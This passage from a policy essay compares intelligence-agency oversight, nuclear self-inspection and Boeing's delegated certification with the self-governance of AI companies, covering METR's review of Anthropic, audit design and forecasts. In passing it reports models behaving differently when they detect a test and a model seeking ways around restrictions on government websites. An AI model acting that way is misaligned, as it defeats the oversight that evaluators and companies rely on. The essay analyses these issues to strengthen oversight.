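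A better channel for complaints might not have changed much. The surveillance court had approved the phone program and the intelligence committees knew about it, so a complaint that it was illegal would have gone to people who had already accepted that it was legal. George Ellard, then the NSA's inspector general, said in 2014 that his office could perhaps have explained to Snowden what he had misunderstood, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the program was unlawful.

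The leak mattered in that case partly because it let the American Civil Liberties Union show that the government was collecting its records. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was collecting their messages. In June the Guardian published a secret order, provided by Snowden, requiring a Verizon company to hand over all its customers' call records. The ACLU was a customer, so a court had to consider whether the collection was legal.

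Within months, by September 2013, the Director of National Intelligence had declassified and published Walton's orders on the alert list and John Bates's opinion on upstream collection. The 2015 law that ended the bulk program also required the government to review the surveillance court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as it could. Congress gave intelligence employees firmer protection from retaliation in 2014 and extended it to contractors in 2018.

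Leaking is not a good substitute for oversight. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents Snowden took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and that their loss had done great damage. But in the years before Snowden's leak, the approved channels never brought the phone program before a court that would hear both sides.

### The opinion that missed its deadline

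The government is failing to meet the publication duty that Congress created after Snowden. On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court issued an opinion on the agencies' filtering tools, which the law gave the government 180 days to declassify and release. According to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, the committee's two leaders, a Republican and a Democrat, wrote on May 1 that they expected publication within 15 days so that the Senate could debate Section 702 properly. The administration did not publish the opinion within that time.

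In a June letter to other senators, Wyden (2026) said he had described the court's findings in a separate, classified letter, which they could read in a secure office. As in 2011, he could not give the public the details, and could say only that the court had found "major compliance problems". He also wrote that searches in the category covering politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI would not explain why.

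The legal deadline to declassify the FISA Court opinion passed on September 13. The Director of National Intelligence is responsible for reviewing and releasing the opinion, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). Starks (2026) reported in *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* that Todd Blanche, now the Attorney General, had assured lawmakers the administration would meet the deadline.

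On October 26, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote to Blanche and the director, Jay Clayton, accusing the administration of flagrantly violating the law. They asked for an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by November 6, according to VPNLab's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026). A coalition of civil liberties groups urged Congress to refuse any renewal of Section 702 while the opinion stayed secret.

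The privacy group EPIC requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act on October 7, and Clayton's office agreed on October 15 to handle the request quickly. The office then ignored two emails asking about progress, according to EPIC's complaint, as described in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026). EPIC sued on November 24.

Parts of the opinion, such as technical details of the tools, may well need to stay secret, and the law already lets the government publish a redacted version. But the law imposes no automatic consequence when the deadline passes. The agencies can keep collecting under the unpublished ruling, which EPIC points out is the only thing allowing the program to continue. Congress could impose a consequence by refusing to renew the law, if enough members care about reading the opinion first.

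### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is the closest thing AI companies have to an outside inspector. But it once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

METR's access has grown a great deal since then. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR staff study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies removed almost nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

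METR's longest visit was to Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with staff. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evaluators saw figures on each stage of training, test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

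METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of model ability, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose the removals. METR published a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss.

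Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, and may even be a safety argument, since few people who worry about an AI race want to publish information that would speed it up. The redactions also protect Anthropic's business. METR's right to disclose them is valuable because an outsider can't separate the two motives. METR's readers know much more than Wyden's constituents do, because METR could publish its conclusions and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

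METR's other report that day covered Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR had also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

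The public sentence was therefore defensible as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty. Readers most needed to know about that uncertainty because Anthropic's own policy counted the threshold as met once the pace doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Only someone who read both versions could have discovered the difference between them.

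METR had been harder on Anthropic's previous report, from February. In May 2026 it judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the sample size and question wording made the results weak evidence. METR did not assess at that stage whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence private. By November it was listing what Anthropic had removed, which is a real improvement in six months.

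METR may also have influenced Anthropic's decision to declare its threshold for AI-accelerated research met, which came five days after the two November reports. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already written that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic also needed its securities filing to be accurate, so METR's influence is likely but hard to prove.

METR runs on donations, so unlike most auditors it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it reviews, but it does need their permission. Anthropic decided what to show METR and can decline to invite it back, and METR has acknowledged that its methods in an earlier review would not have held up against a company trying to game them. An inspector general can demand a file that the department would rather withhold, and Congress can go further. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena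 Anthropic, which would at least let people the company did not choose see the redacted evidence.

### Trustees and directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power over the company than METR does, since it can choose a majority of the directors. Its trustees are also better protected than an inspector general, because they have no financial stake in Anthropic and pick their own successors, so the chief executive cannot simply replace them. But under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

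The trust is much less effective at finding things out. Trustees rely on the information management sends them, work part-time and have no known investigative staff. Their visible results are appointments, such as that of Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the board in May 2025. Neither the trustees nor Anthropic has announced any challenge by the trustees to a decision about a model.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a similar weakness. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and its members have included Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA from 2018 to 2024. In OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, Kolter stayed off the board of the for-profit company but gained the right to attend its meetings and see its safety information. This keeps him at some distance from the directors who answer to investors.

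In November 2025 an interviewer asked Kolter whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release. He declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. The public therefore can't tell whether the committee has been strict or has approved everything. In Sinnar's terms, trustees and directors are closer to advisors than to reviewers, even though they have far more formal power than the civil rights office she studied. They could gain some of a reviewer's advantages cheaply by hiring a few technical investigators of their own and publishing the number of releases they delayed.

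### Employees who speak up

An AI company's engineers can see things that no outsider would think to ask about. But until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused, although he believed the shares were worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI apologized, let people keep their shares and released former staff from the restriction.

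Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is closer to Drake's, though the consequences were much smaller. He says OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sending its board a memo that said the company could not protect its secrets from foreign spies, and that it brought up the memo when it fired him in 2024. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal and accused him of leaking information.

In October 2024 Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy with a commitment not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same month. Employees can enforce these documents more easily than the rest of a safety framework, because they know what they signed.

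California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at AI companies since January 2026. If employees assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, their company may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. An engineer in another department who discovers the same problem is not covered and has to rely on more general employment law.

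The California provision also does not cover going to the press. European law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have applied to violations of its AI Act, and they can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act or when the danger is imminent. Those conditions are closer to the situation Snowden thought he was in. The rules would not help an employee worried about something dangerous but legal, as are many of the things people at AI companies worry about.

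An AI employee who goes to a reporter usually risks being sued and losing their career, while Snowden faced decades in prison. Leaks should therefore be more common from AI companies than from intelligence agencies, and they already seem to be. OpenAI's exit agreements were in place for years without its lawyers, executives or board ending them, and the company dropped them within days of their becoming public.

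In 2014 the privacy board could tell the president to end a program that was still running, partly because the law gave it the right to see the files whether or not the agencies liked its conclusions. A reviewer who needs an invitation probably won't go that far. Of the first ten reports by outside reviewers after December 2026 that draw on confidential evidence Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind provided voluntarily, at least six will dispute some of the company's evidence or reasoning, and none will recommend that the company stop training, using or selling a particular model. If this prediction fails, a recommendation to stop would be more informative than a shortfall in disputes, especially if the company then invited the same reviewer back.

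## How far the comparison carries

Every prediction so far assumes that people at AI companies will behave much as people at the FBI and the NSA did. They could behave worse, because no surveillance court watches them, or better, because they don't face decades in prison for talking to a reporter. Such differences matter only if they affect the conditions that caused the agencies' failures.

### Law, rivals and staff

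An agency that breaks its minimization procedures has disobeyed a court order, while most of an AI company's safety framework is a promise. California does now require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation programs for other industries, writes in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* that the federal government's recent executive order on AI relies mainly on cooperation between officials and developers. The organization also complains that the order does not encourage independent self-regulation.

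Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They rated four ways of getting AI developers to protect their systems. Self-regulation with some government help came last, with a "low" for both the security it would achieve and the likelihood of compliance. Standards enforced by the government scored "high" on both, but would burden the industry most. These ratings are expert judgments about security against theft and tampering, which is only part of what a safety framework covers.

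Binding law did not ensure that the agencies complied. Berman, in *Reimagining Surveillance Law*, compiled two decades of violations and concluded that they were "the norm, not the exception". The law helped mainly by letting outsiders learn of violations and demand changes, as they did over the FBI's searches. Without that pressure, AI companies will probably fix and disclose less. They may also record fewer violations, because a company can amend an inconvenient rule instead of breaking it.

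Competition can also discourage AI companies from reducing the risk of disasters. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market pressure works reasonably well on faults that customers can see, such as a chatbot inventing facts. But customers can't see a small chance of catastrophe, and a company that spends months reducing it may fall behind a rival. Trout works for a company that insures AI and favors making some insurance compulsory, but the argument about competition doesn't depend on compulsory insurance.

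The agencies were under pressure too. They feared missing an attack, and Berman recalls that Michael Hayden liked to talk of getting "chalk dust" on the NSA's cleats, meaning that it should operate right up to the legal limit. AI companies fear losing the race instead, which makes their position somewhat worse than the agencies', but not completely different.

The companies' best advantage is that their staff are free to speak out. This should shorten the delay between a company noticing a violation and outsiders hearing about it, but it does little to expose problems that nobody has noticed. No leaker could have exposed the NSA's faulty alert list in 2007, because the people who knew how the list worked did not know what the agency had told the court.

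### What nobody can measure or take back

Searching for an American without a lawyer's approval is a violation, and an auditor with the records can confirm it in minutes. A capability threshold is much harder to apply. Testers have to estimate what a more skilled or patient user could do with a model, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Even *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favor of compulsory outside testing, concedes that the necessary tests don't exist yet.

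This uncertainty makes clear breaches rarer and arguments about interpretation more common. It strengthens the lesson of Stellar Wind, since a company that wants to proceed can usually point to some honest uncertainty. It also makes predictions based on counting violations less reliable, because the company and its critics may disagree about whether one occurred.

Intelligence agencies and AI labs also differ in what they can undo. In 2018 the NSA deleted hundreds of millions of call and text records after discovering that it had received some without authority. Deletion stops further misuse, though it can't undo an investigation that the records have already prompted. Once outsiders have copied a model's weights, the lab can't delete their copies. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that even researchers who liken AI chips to uranium see no direct nuclear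 parallel to this danger.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models on servers they control, so they can withdraw a bad release unless somebody has stolen the weights. But a model can do damage before it is released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that companies already use new models internally, sometimes long before the public gets them.

The agencies may lose some of their own ability to delete data. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains that their rules assume databases, whereas a trained model retains patterns from its data without storing the records in the usual way. An agency could delete an improperly collected email but keep a model trained on it.

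Fewer mistakes are acceptable when the harm can't be undone, but irreversibility doesn't help us predict how often companies will make them. Most of the successes in the intelligence record came after the violation, when somebody found it, reported it and stopped it from happening again. A violation rate of 1.4 percent is decent for 9,089 database searches but would be terrible for decisions about whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon.

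### A record built from confessions

We know about the agencies' failures because they logged many of them, reported them to a court, and later had to publish some of the court's opinions. Leaks supplied much of the rest. An institution that didn't record or disclose its violations would appear to have fewer of them. Suppose an agency and a company each commit 100 violations in a year. The agency finds 60 and publishes them all, while the company finds ten and publishes two. The public record would then show 30 times as many violations at the agency, even though both committed the same number.

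AI companies are closer to the second institution. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many developers disclose too little about their testing and governance for outsiders to verify their safety claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published frameworks of 12 companies and gave seven of them zero on internal audit. Some of those seven may have internal auditors they don't mention, but a company without any will find fewer of its own violations.

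The companies' future record may be selective in a different way. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI* proposes that an AI company's review body should deliberate with a company lawyer present, so that its findings are legally privileged. Plaintiffs could not demand the findings, but the company could release them when they helped its defense. Historians of such a company would therefore work mainly from findings that favored it.

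The agencies' record also leaves out violations that nobody found, which makes the agencies look better than they were. Besides the filter, the FBI may have had other ways of searching that went uncounted. The record omits some good decisions too, such as Paul Abbate's refusals to approve FBI searches.

The delays in four well-known NSA cases ran from about 18 months to more than five years. These cases are well known because they were serious, and a mistake corrected within a week seldom produces a court opinion. Violations that are still undiscovered are also missing, because they have no delay to measure yet. The typical delay could therefore be much shorter or much longer than in these four cases.

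Some of the evidence depends less on which cases became notorious. Auditors did not choose the 29 wiretap applications they reviewed because of known scandals, and the National Security Division checked every search the FBI had labeled as a search for Americans, whatever the outcome. Predictions based on reviews like these deserve more confidence than predictions based on a few notorious cases.

### The nuclear industry's private inspectors

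Secretive organizations that do technically difficult work can police themselves well in the right conditions. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By December American utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The fullest account of INPO comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which in 2011 considered it as a model for oil companies.

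INPO sent about 20 people to each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing their findings.

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and announced a grade for every site, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A plant that got a 5 had to shut down, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

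The grades also affected insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer could see them and charged the best plants less. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from 1984 onward, including workers asleep on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the owner's response, so it kept returning and writing letters. Its concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to order the plant shut down. INPO then criticized the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

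By 2011 the industry had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s. The federal government had also tightened its regulation after Three Mile Island, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, and the oil spill inquiry concluded only that INPO "does appear to have helped". The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that INPO had inspected some plants too gently and was funded by the industry. But the NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, described INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

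INPO kept its grades from the public, so secrecy alone does not ruin self-policing. INPO's self-policing depended on the other chief executives and the insurer learning the grades, and on the NRC hearing about serious problems. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also keeps its proceedings confidential, but nobody has said that it shares them with the chief executives of rival companies such as Google.

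AI companies lack most of the conditions that helped INPO. American utilities mostly sold electricity in their own territories, so they lost little by sharing better procedures with one another. They ran similar reactors at fixed sites, under a regulator that could take away their licenses. They had also just watched one company's accident damage the whole industry. Trout sees the beginnings of an equivalent in the Frontier Model Forum, a group the leading AI companies set up, but thinks it "has a very long way to go".

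Outside review of AI labs is also much smaller in scale so far. INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). METR's longest visit to Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks.

INPO may now be under strain. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier program by April 2026. Several of the newcomers come from Silicon Valley. The NRC plans to reduce its own inspections, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the AI industry, argues that AI companies' demand for electricity has put regulators under unprecedented pressure to reconsider their safety standards. If so, AI companies are helping to weaken one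 of the best precedents for letting them regulate themselves.

### Boeing's employees, acting for the government

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software acting on one faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane as safe, but had delegated much of the work to Boeing, as Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* explains. Boeing paid and managed the employees who acted as the FAA's representatives.

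*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, reports that Boeing had certified 96 percent of the MAX's parts itself. It also cites internal surveys in which 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. No secrecy law prevented Boeing's engineers from resigning and calling a newspaper, yet many were afraid to speak up even inside the company. The freedom of AI companies' staff to speak out is therefore probably a weaker safeguard than it appears.

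The MAX case partly resembles the Carter Page case, because the reviewers again relied on the people they were reviewing. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software, although a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. But *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that Boeing's managers often overruled technical experts who raised concerns. That is a different failure, because people with the crucial information spoke up and were overruled, and it counts against the prediction that AI companies' reviewers will mostly approve bad releases out of ignorance.

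Boeing also benefited from calling the MAX a version of an old plane. *Boeing 737 Max*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports that the FAA examined existing technology less strictly and assumed that new 737s were largely the same as approved ones. An AI company that releases an upgraded model every few months is similarly tempted to treat each one as a small change from the last.

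Roberts's *The FAA delegating safety assessments to Boeing is not new* recounts how critics attacked the FAA in the mid-1990s for delegating too much to Boeing on the 777. The plane then built up an excellent safety record, which made the critics look wrong. In 2011, the year Boeing announced the 737 MAX, the National Commission's report praised the engineers who worked for manufacturers such as Boeing and approved data for the FAA, calling the arrangement "a good example" of industry and government sharing experts. The same chapter recommended INPO to oil companies.

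Someone who admires INPO in 2026 could be making the same mistake, because a system can look sound for decades before it fails. The table compares conditions in the two industries with those at AI companies.

| | Nuclear utilities under INPO | Boeing before the crashes | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking | INPO staff and people from other utilities | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Company staff, plus outsiders the company invites |
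| Who hears bad news | Other chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the regulator | Boeing's managers, and the FAA if somebody tells it | Company leaders, and the public if the company publishes |
| Who can force a stop | The NRC | The FAA | Mainly the company's own leaders and directors |
| Competition | Little between most utilities | Strong, from Airbus | Intense |

On these measures, AI companies are much closer to Boeing than to the utilities, except that Boeing had a regulator that could ground its planes.

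### The case that the comparison misleads

A skeptic could argue that spy agencies are a very poor guide to AI companies, and that the agencies' failures may mostly reflect the effects of secrecy. The NSA and FBI made millions of small decisions under intricate rules, and the people affected almost never found out. An AI company makes a few dozen large decisions a year under a policy that anyone can read. Customers, rivals and independent researchers start testing its product within hours of release, and many of its employees took the job because they worry about AI safety. The company can also use software to read every transcript from its AI agents, whereas the Justice Department had to send lawyers to sample the FBI's work. Finally, the evidence on intelligence oversight comes from one country and from cases that are famous because something went wrong.

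This argument is right about public releases but less convincing about what happens before them. Customers can't test a model that a company uses only internally, or see a training run that nobody monitored. Those activities are nearly as hidden from the public as the NSA's alert list was.

More importantly, the worst failures in the intelligence record did not depend on secrecy. Officials approved the Page applications because they relied on a file the investigators had prepared. The NSA misinformed the court because no single person understood the whole system. Boeing misled its regulator in an unclassified industry with a strong competitor, millions of customers and a watchful press.

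Hatz's review of 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology helps explain why such lessons can apply in other fields. Copying an institution from one field to another requires much more similarity between them than applying a warning does. INPO's model may fail at AI companies because they compete with one another, but a reviewer who depends on the applicant for facts can be misled in any industry. Hatz defends analogies as a source of policy ideas, though, and we can't infer from a warning how often the problem will occur.

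### What other writers conclude

Few people have compared AI companies directly with intelligence agencies. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* comes close, but it concerns the government's use of AI. It argues from the history of surveillance that internal oversight alone is unlikely to protect people's rights, and that determined agency lawyers may interpret AI safeguards away. It recommended the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model before the board lost most of its members. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes federal inspectors general as its model for auditing a single national AI project, and was published six months after President Trump's mass dismissal of inspectors general.

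In *Searching for Accountability Under FISA*, Margulies (2021) says he thinks the FBI captured its Justice Department reviewers because it had better information and a reputation for knowing best. Without commitment from the people involved, he writes, "FISA is just a flow chart". His diagnosis fits AI companies well, though he doesn't discuss them. Their frameworks contain some very good procedures, but these also depend on the commitment of the people who carry them out.

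There is surprisingly broad agreement that companies should not have the last word. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes from the Boeing case that auditors must be genuinely independent of the companies they check. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, suggested that an AI self-regulatory body could work if a federal agency made the final decision on blocking a release. Google has proposed a body modeled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing models in the United States, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that the body's funding and access to models are unsettled. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that decisions about managing the gravest risks should not be made "by private companies acting alone".

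Companies may have commercial reasons for saying this, since one federal rulebook could spare them 50 state ones. But they still concede the comparison's main point, which makes it hard to call the comparison unfair to self-governance.

### Which predictions survive

The lessons behind the six predictions are more reliable than the predictions, because several of the predictions depend on a company admitting something. The differences in law and record-keeping suggest that companies will admit less than the intelligence agencies had to. The probabilities below are rough judgments, not calculations from data.

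| Prediction | Strongest support | Main doubt | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies loosen their rules around at least three of the next five threshold announcements | Stellar Wind; Anthropic's 2025 revision | They have already dropped some of their strictest promises | 35 percent |
| In at least two of the first three bad releases, reviewers lacked the crucial information | The wiretap audits; Boeing | Managers may overrule reviewers who know | 55 percent |
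| By the end of 2028, a violation recurs after retraining, and none recurs after a technical fix | The FBI's search reforms | Companies need not disclose repeats | 30 percent |
| At least three of the first five dated disclosures come more than 60 days after the problem began, mostly because nobody had noticed | The NSA's four late reports | Automated monitoring may be faster | 60 percent |
| By the end of 2028, two companies admit to long gaps in their logs, and one can't reconstruct what happened | The FBI's filter | It needs two separate admissions | 35 percent |
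| At least six of the next ten outside reviews dispute a company's case, and none recommends stopping a model | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Less critical reviewers may write many of the ten | 55 percent |

The first prediction is unlikely to come true, even though the pattern it describes is plausible. Suppose each announcement has a 40 percent chance of coming with a looser rule, which would be a troubling rate. If the five cases were independent, the chance of this happening at least three times would be about 32 percent. They are not fully independent, because one revision can fall within 90 days of several announcements, so 35 percent seems fair. Looser rules in two of the five cases would still be a bad sign about written commitments, even though the prediction would have failed.

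The prediction about retraining and technical fixes has another weakness. The FBI's software had to restrain agents who were mostly careless or confused, but an AI company's software also has to restrain models that sometimes look for a way around a restriction, as Claude did on government websites. Even without that problem, the NSA's technical fixes worked less well than the FBI's. If an analyst suspects a block has failed, a lawyer can ask the analyst what happened, but a model's account of its own behavior may not be reliable.

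The forecast about late discovery deserves the most confidence, although its best-known examples are the most affected by selection. It depends on systems being too complicated for any one person to understand, which is clearly true at the NSA, the FBI and AI companies. Companies' better monitoring should shorten the delays from years to months, but a delay of two months is enough for the forecast to hold.

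## What the record implies for scaling policies and review boards

Most of the failures at the FBI and the NSA had ordinary causes. Reviewers read files that the applicants had prepared, software let people act without approval, and auditors sampled only logged activity. The FBI also kept no record of the searches its leaders refused. A company can design a review board to avoid each of these problems, though every fix takes time and will annoy some people. Putting the same difficult release decision before two differently designed boards gives a fair idea of what the fixes achieve.

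### One model and two boards

Suppose an AI company finishes testing a new model on March 1. Its main rival will launch a model on March 15, and the company's executives want to release theirs first. The company's safety framework sets the threshold for cyberattack ability at 60 solved tasks out of 100, and the new model solved 56.

That score is less reassuring than it looks. With only 100 tasks, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 66 percent. The testers were also in a hurry, so they gave the model only one attempt at each task, but a real attacker could try many times. One tester later gave it ten attempts each at 20 of the tasks, and it solved 14. The product team left this result out of its file for the board because it thought 20 tasks were too few to mean much. Nobody lied, and the team was right that such a small test proves little by itself.

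The advisory board reads the product team's file, advises the chief executive and keeps no record of what it advises against. The gatekeeper board has its own access to the test data. The company's servers block the release of any model version the board has not approved, and the board records dated reasons for every approval and refusal. An outside reviewer looks for uses of the company's models that the board never reviewed.

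| Date | What happens | Advisory board | Gatekeeper board |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The product team submits its file | Learns that the model scored 56; can question only the product team | Finds the extra run in the test logs; can question the testers |
| March 3 | The board meets | Advises release; the chief executive could have ignored advice to wait | Withholds approval and orders ten attempts at all 100 tasks |
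| March 5 | The head of product asks the directors to amend the framework so that only single attempts count | Does not hear about it | Sends the directors its dated reasons for the hold, but can't stop them from agreeing |
| March 6 | Sales staff are letting three customers try the model on separate servers | Does not know | Hears about it from the outside reviewer, who compared server records with the board's approvals; ends the trial |
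| March 9 | The longer test, if anyone ordered it, produces a score of 67 | Never learns the score | Keeps the release closed until engineers add the required safeguards |
| A year later | The directors ask how well review is working | Has no record of its objections | Can show every refusal and what happened next |

With the advisory board, the company releases the model on March 10, without the safeguards its own framework requires. With the gatekeeper board, engineers spend ten days adding them, and the company launches on March 19, four days after its rival. If the longer test had produced a score of 58, the gatekeeper board could have approved the model on March 9 and the company would still have launched first.

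The advisory board's members may be as careful as the gatekeeper's, but they approved the model because they read a worse file. A lock on the release servers would not have helped, since they would have unlocked it. Access to the test data would have helped even without a lock, because the chief executive would have had to overrule people who knew about the extra run. A company that can make only one change should therefore give its board access to the test data. The lock is more useful against people who forget or avoid the board, and the FBI's experience with default settings suggests there will be many of them.

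The gatekeeper board would also miss things. If no tester had tried ten attempts, the logs would have contained nothing for the board to find, and a member would have had to think of the question unprompted. The directors can still change the framework or replace the board. Any board members who own shares in the company also gain from an early launch.

### What an audit would catch

A company could instead let releases go ahead and audit some of them afterward. Suppose an auditor examines a quarter of the releases, chosen at random, and has an 80 percent chance of noticing when a file leaves out an important fact. The chance of catching any particular omission is then 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 percent.

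The audit is better at revealing that a company has a problem at all. If five of the 20 files lack an important fact, the auditor has about a 71 percent chance of catching at least one. The directors could then order a check of the 15 files the auditor did not examine.

| Audit plan | Share of omissions caught |
|---|---|
| 5 of 20 releases at random | 20 percent |
| 5 of 20 at random, with auditors who never miss an omission | 25 percent |
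| 10 of 20 at random | 40 percent |
| All 20 | 80 percent |
| The 4 releases nearest a threshold, plus 1 of the other 16 at random | 50 percent, if the 4 contain 60 percent of the omissions |

Better auditors add only five percentage points, while doubling the sample adds 20. Choosing releases close to a threshold adds 30 points without any extra audits, provided that people leave out more in those cases, which seems likely because they have more to gain. But a team could then escape an audit by reporting a score well below the threshold, much as FBI staff could avoid extra checks by labeling an American as a foreigner. The single random audit has only a one in 16 chance of picking such a file, so a company worried about this should add a few more random audits.

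The assumed 80 percent is also generous. The auditors who examined the FBI's 29 wiretap applications did not look for omitted facts, so their chance of finding one was close to zero.

### Auditors who report to the directors

Banks and most listed companies already employ internal auditors, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that AI companies should too. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board of directors instead of its senior managers. Usually, product teams manage the risks of what they build, and specialists in areas such as security and compliance support and challenge them. The internal auditors check whether these arrangements work.

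Schuett's best argument is about what directors know. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that estimate. In the March example, an auditor could have warned the directors months earlier that giving a model only one attempt at each test understates what it can do. Employees could also take their concerns to the auditors without sending sensitive information outside the company.

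Schuett admits that managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors, and the FBI's demotion of its own audit office shows that they can also do so formally. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Internal audit can also slow releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods. Fixing those flaws might have added weeks or months.

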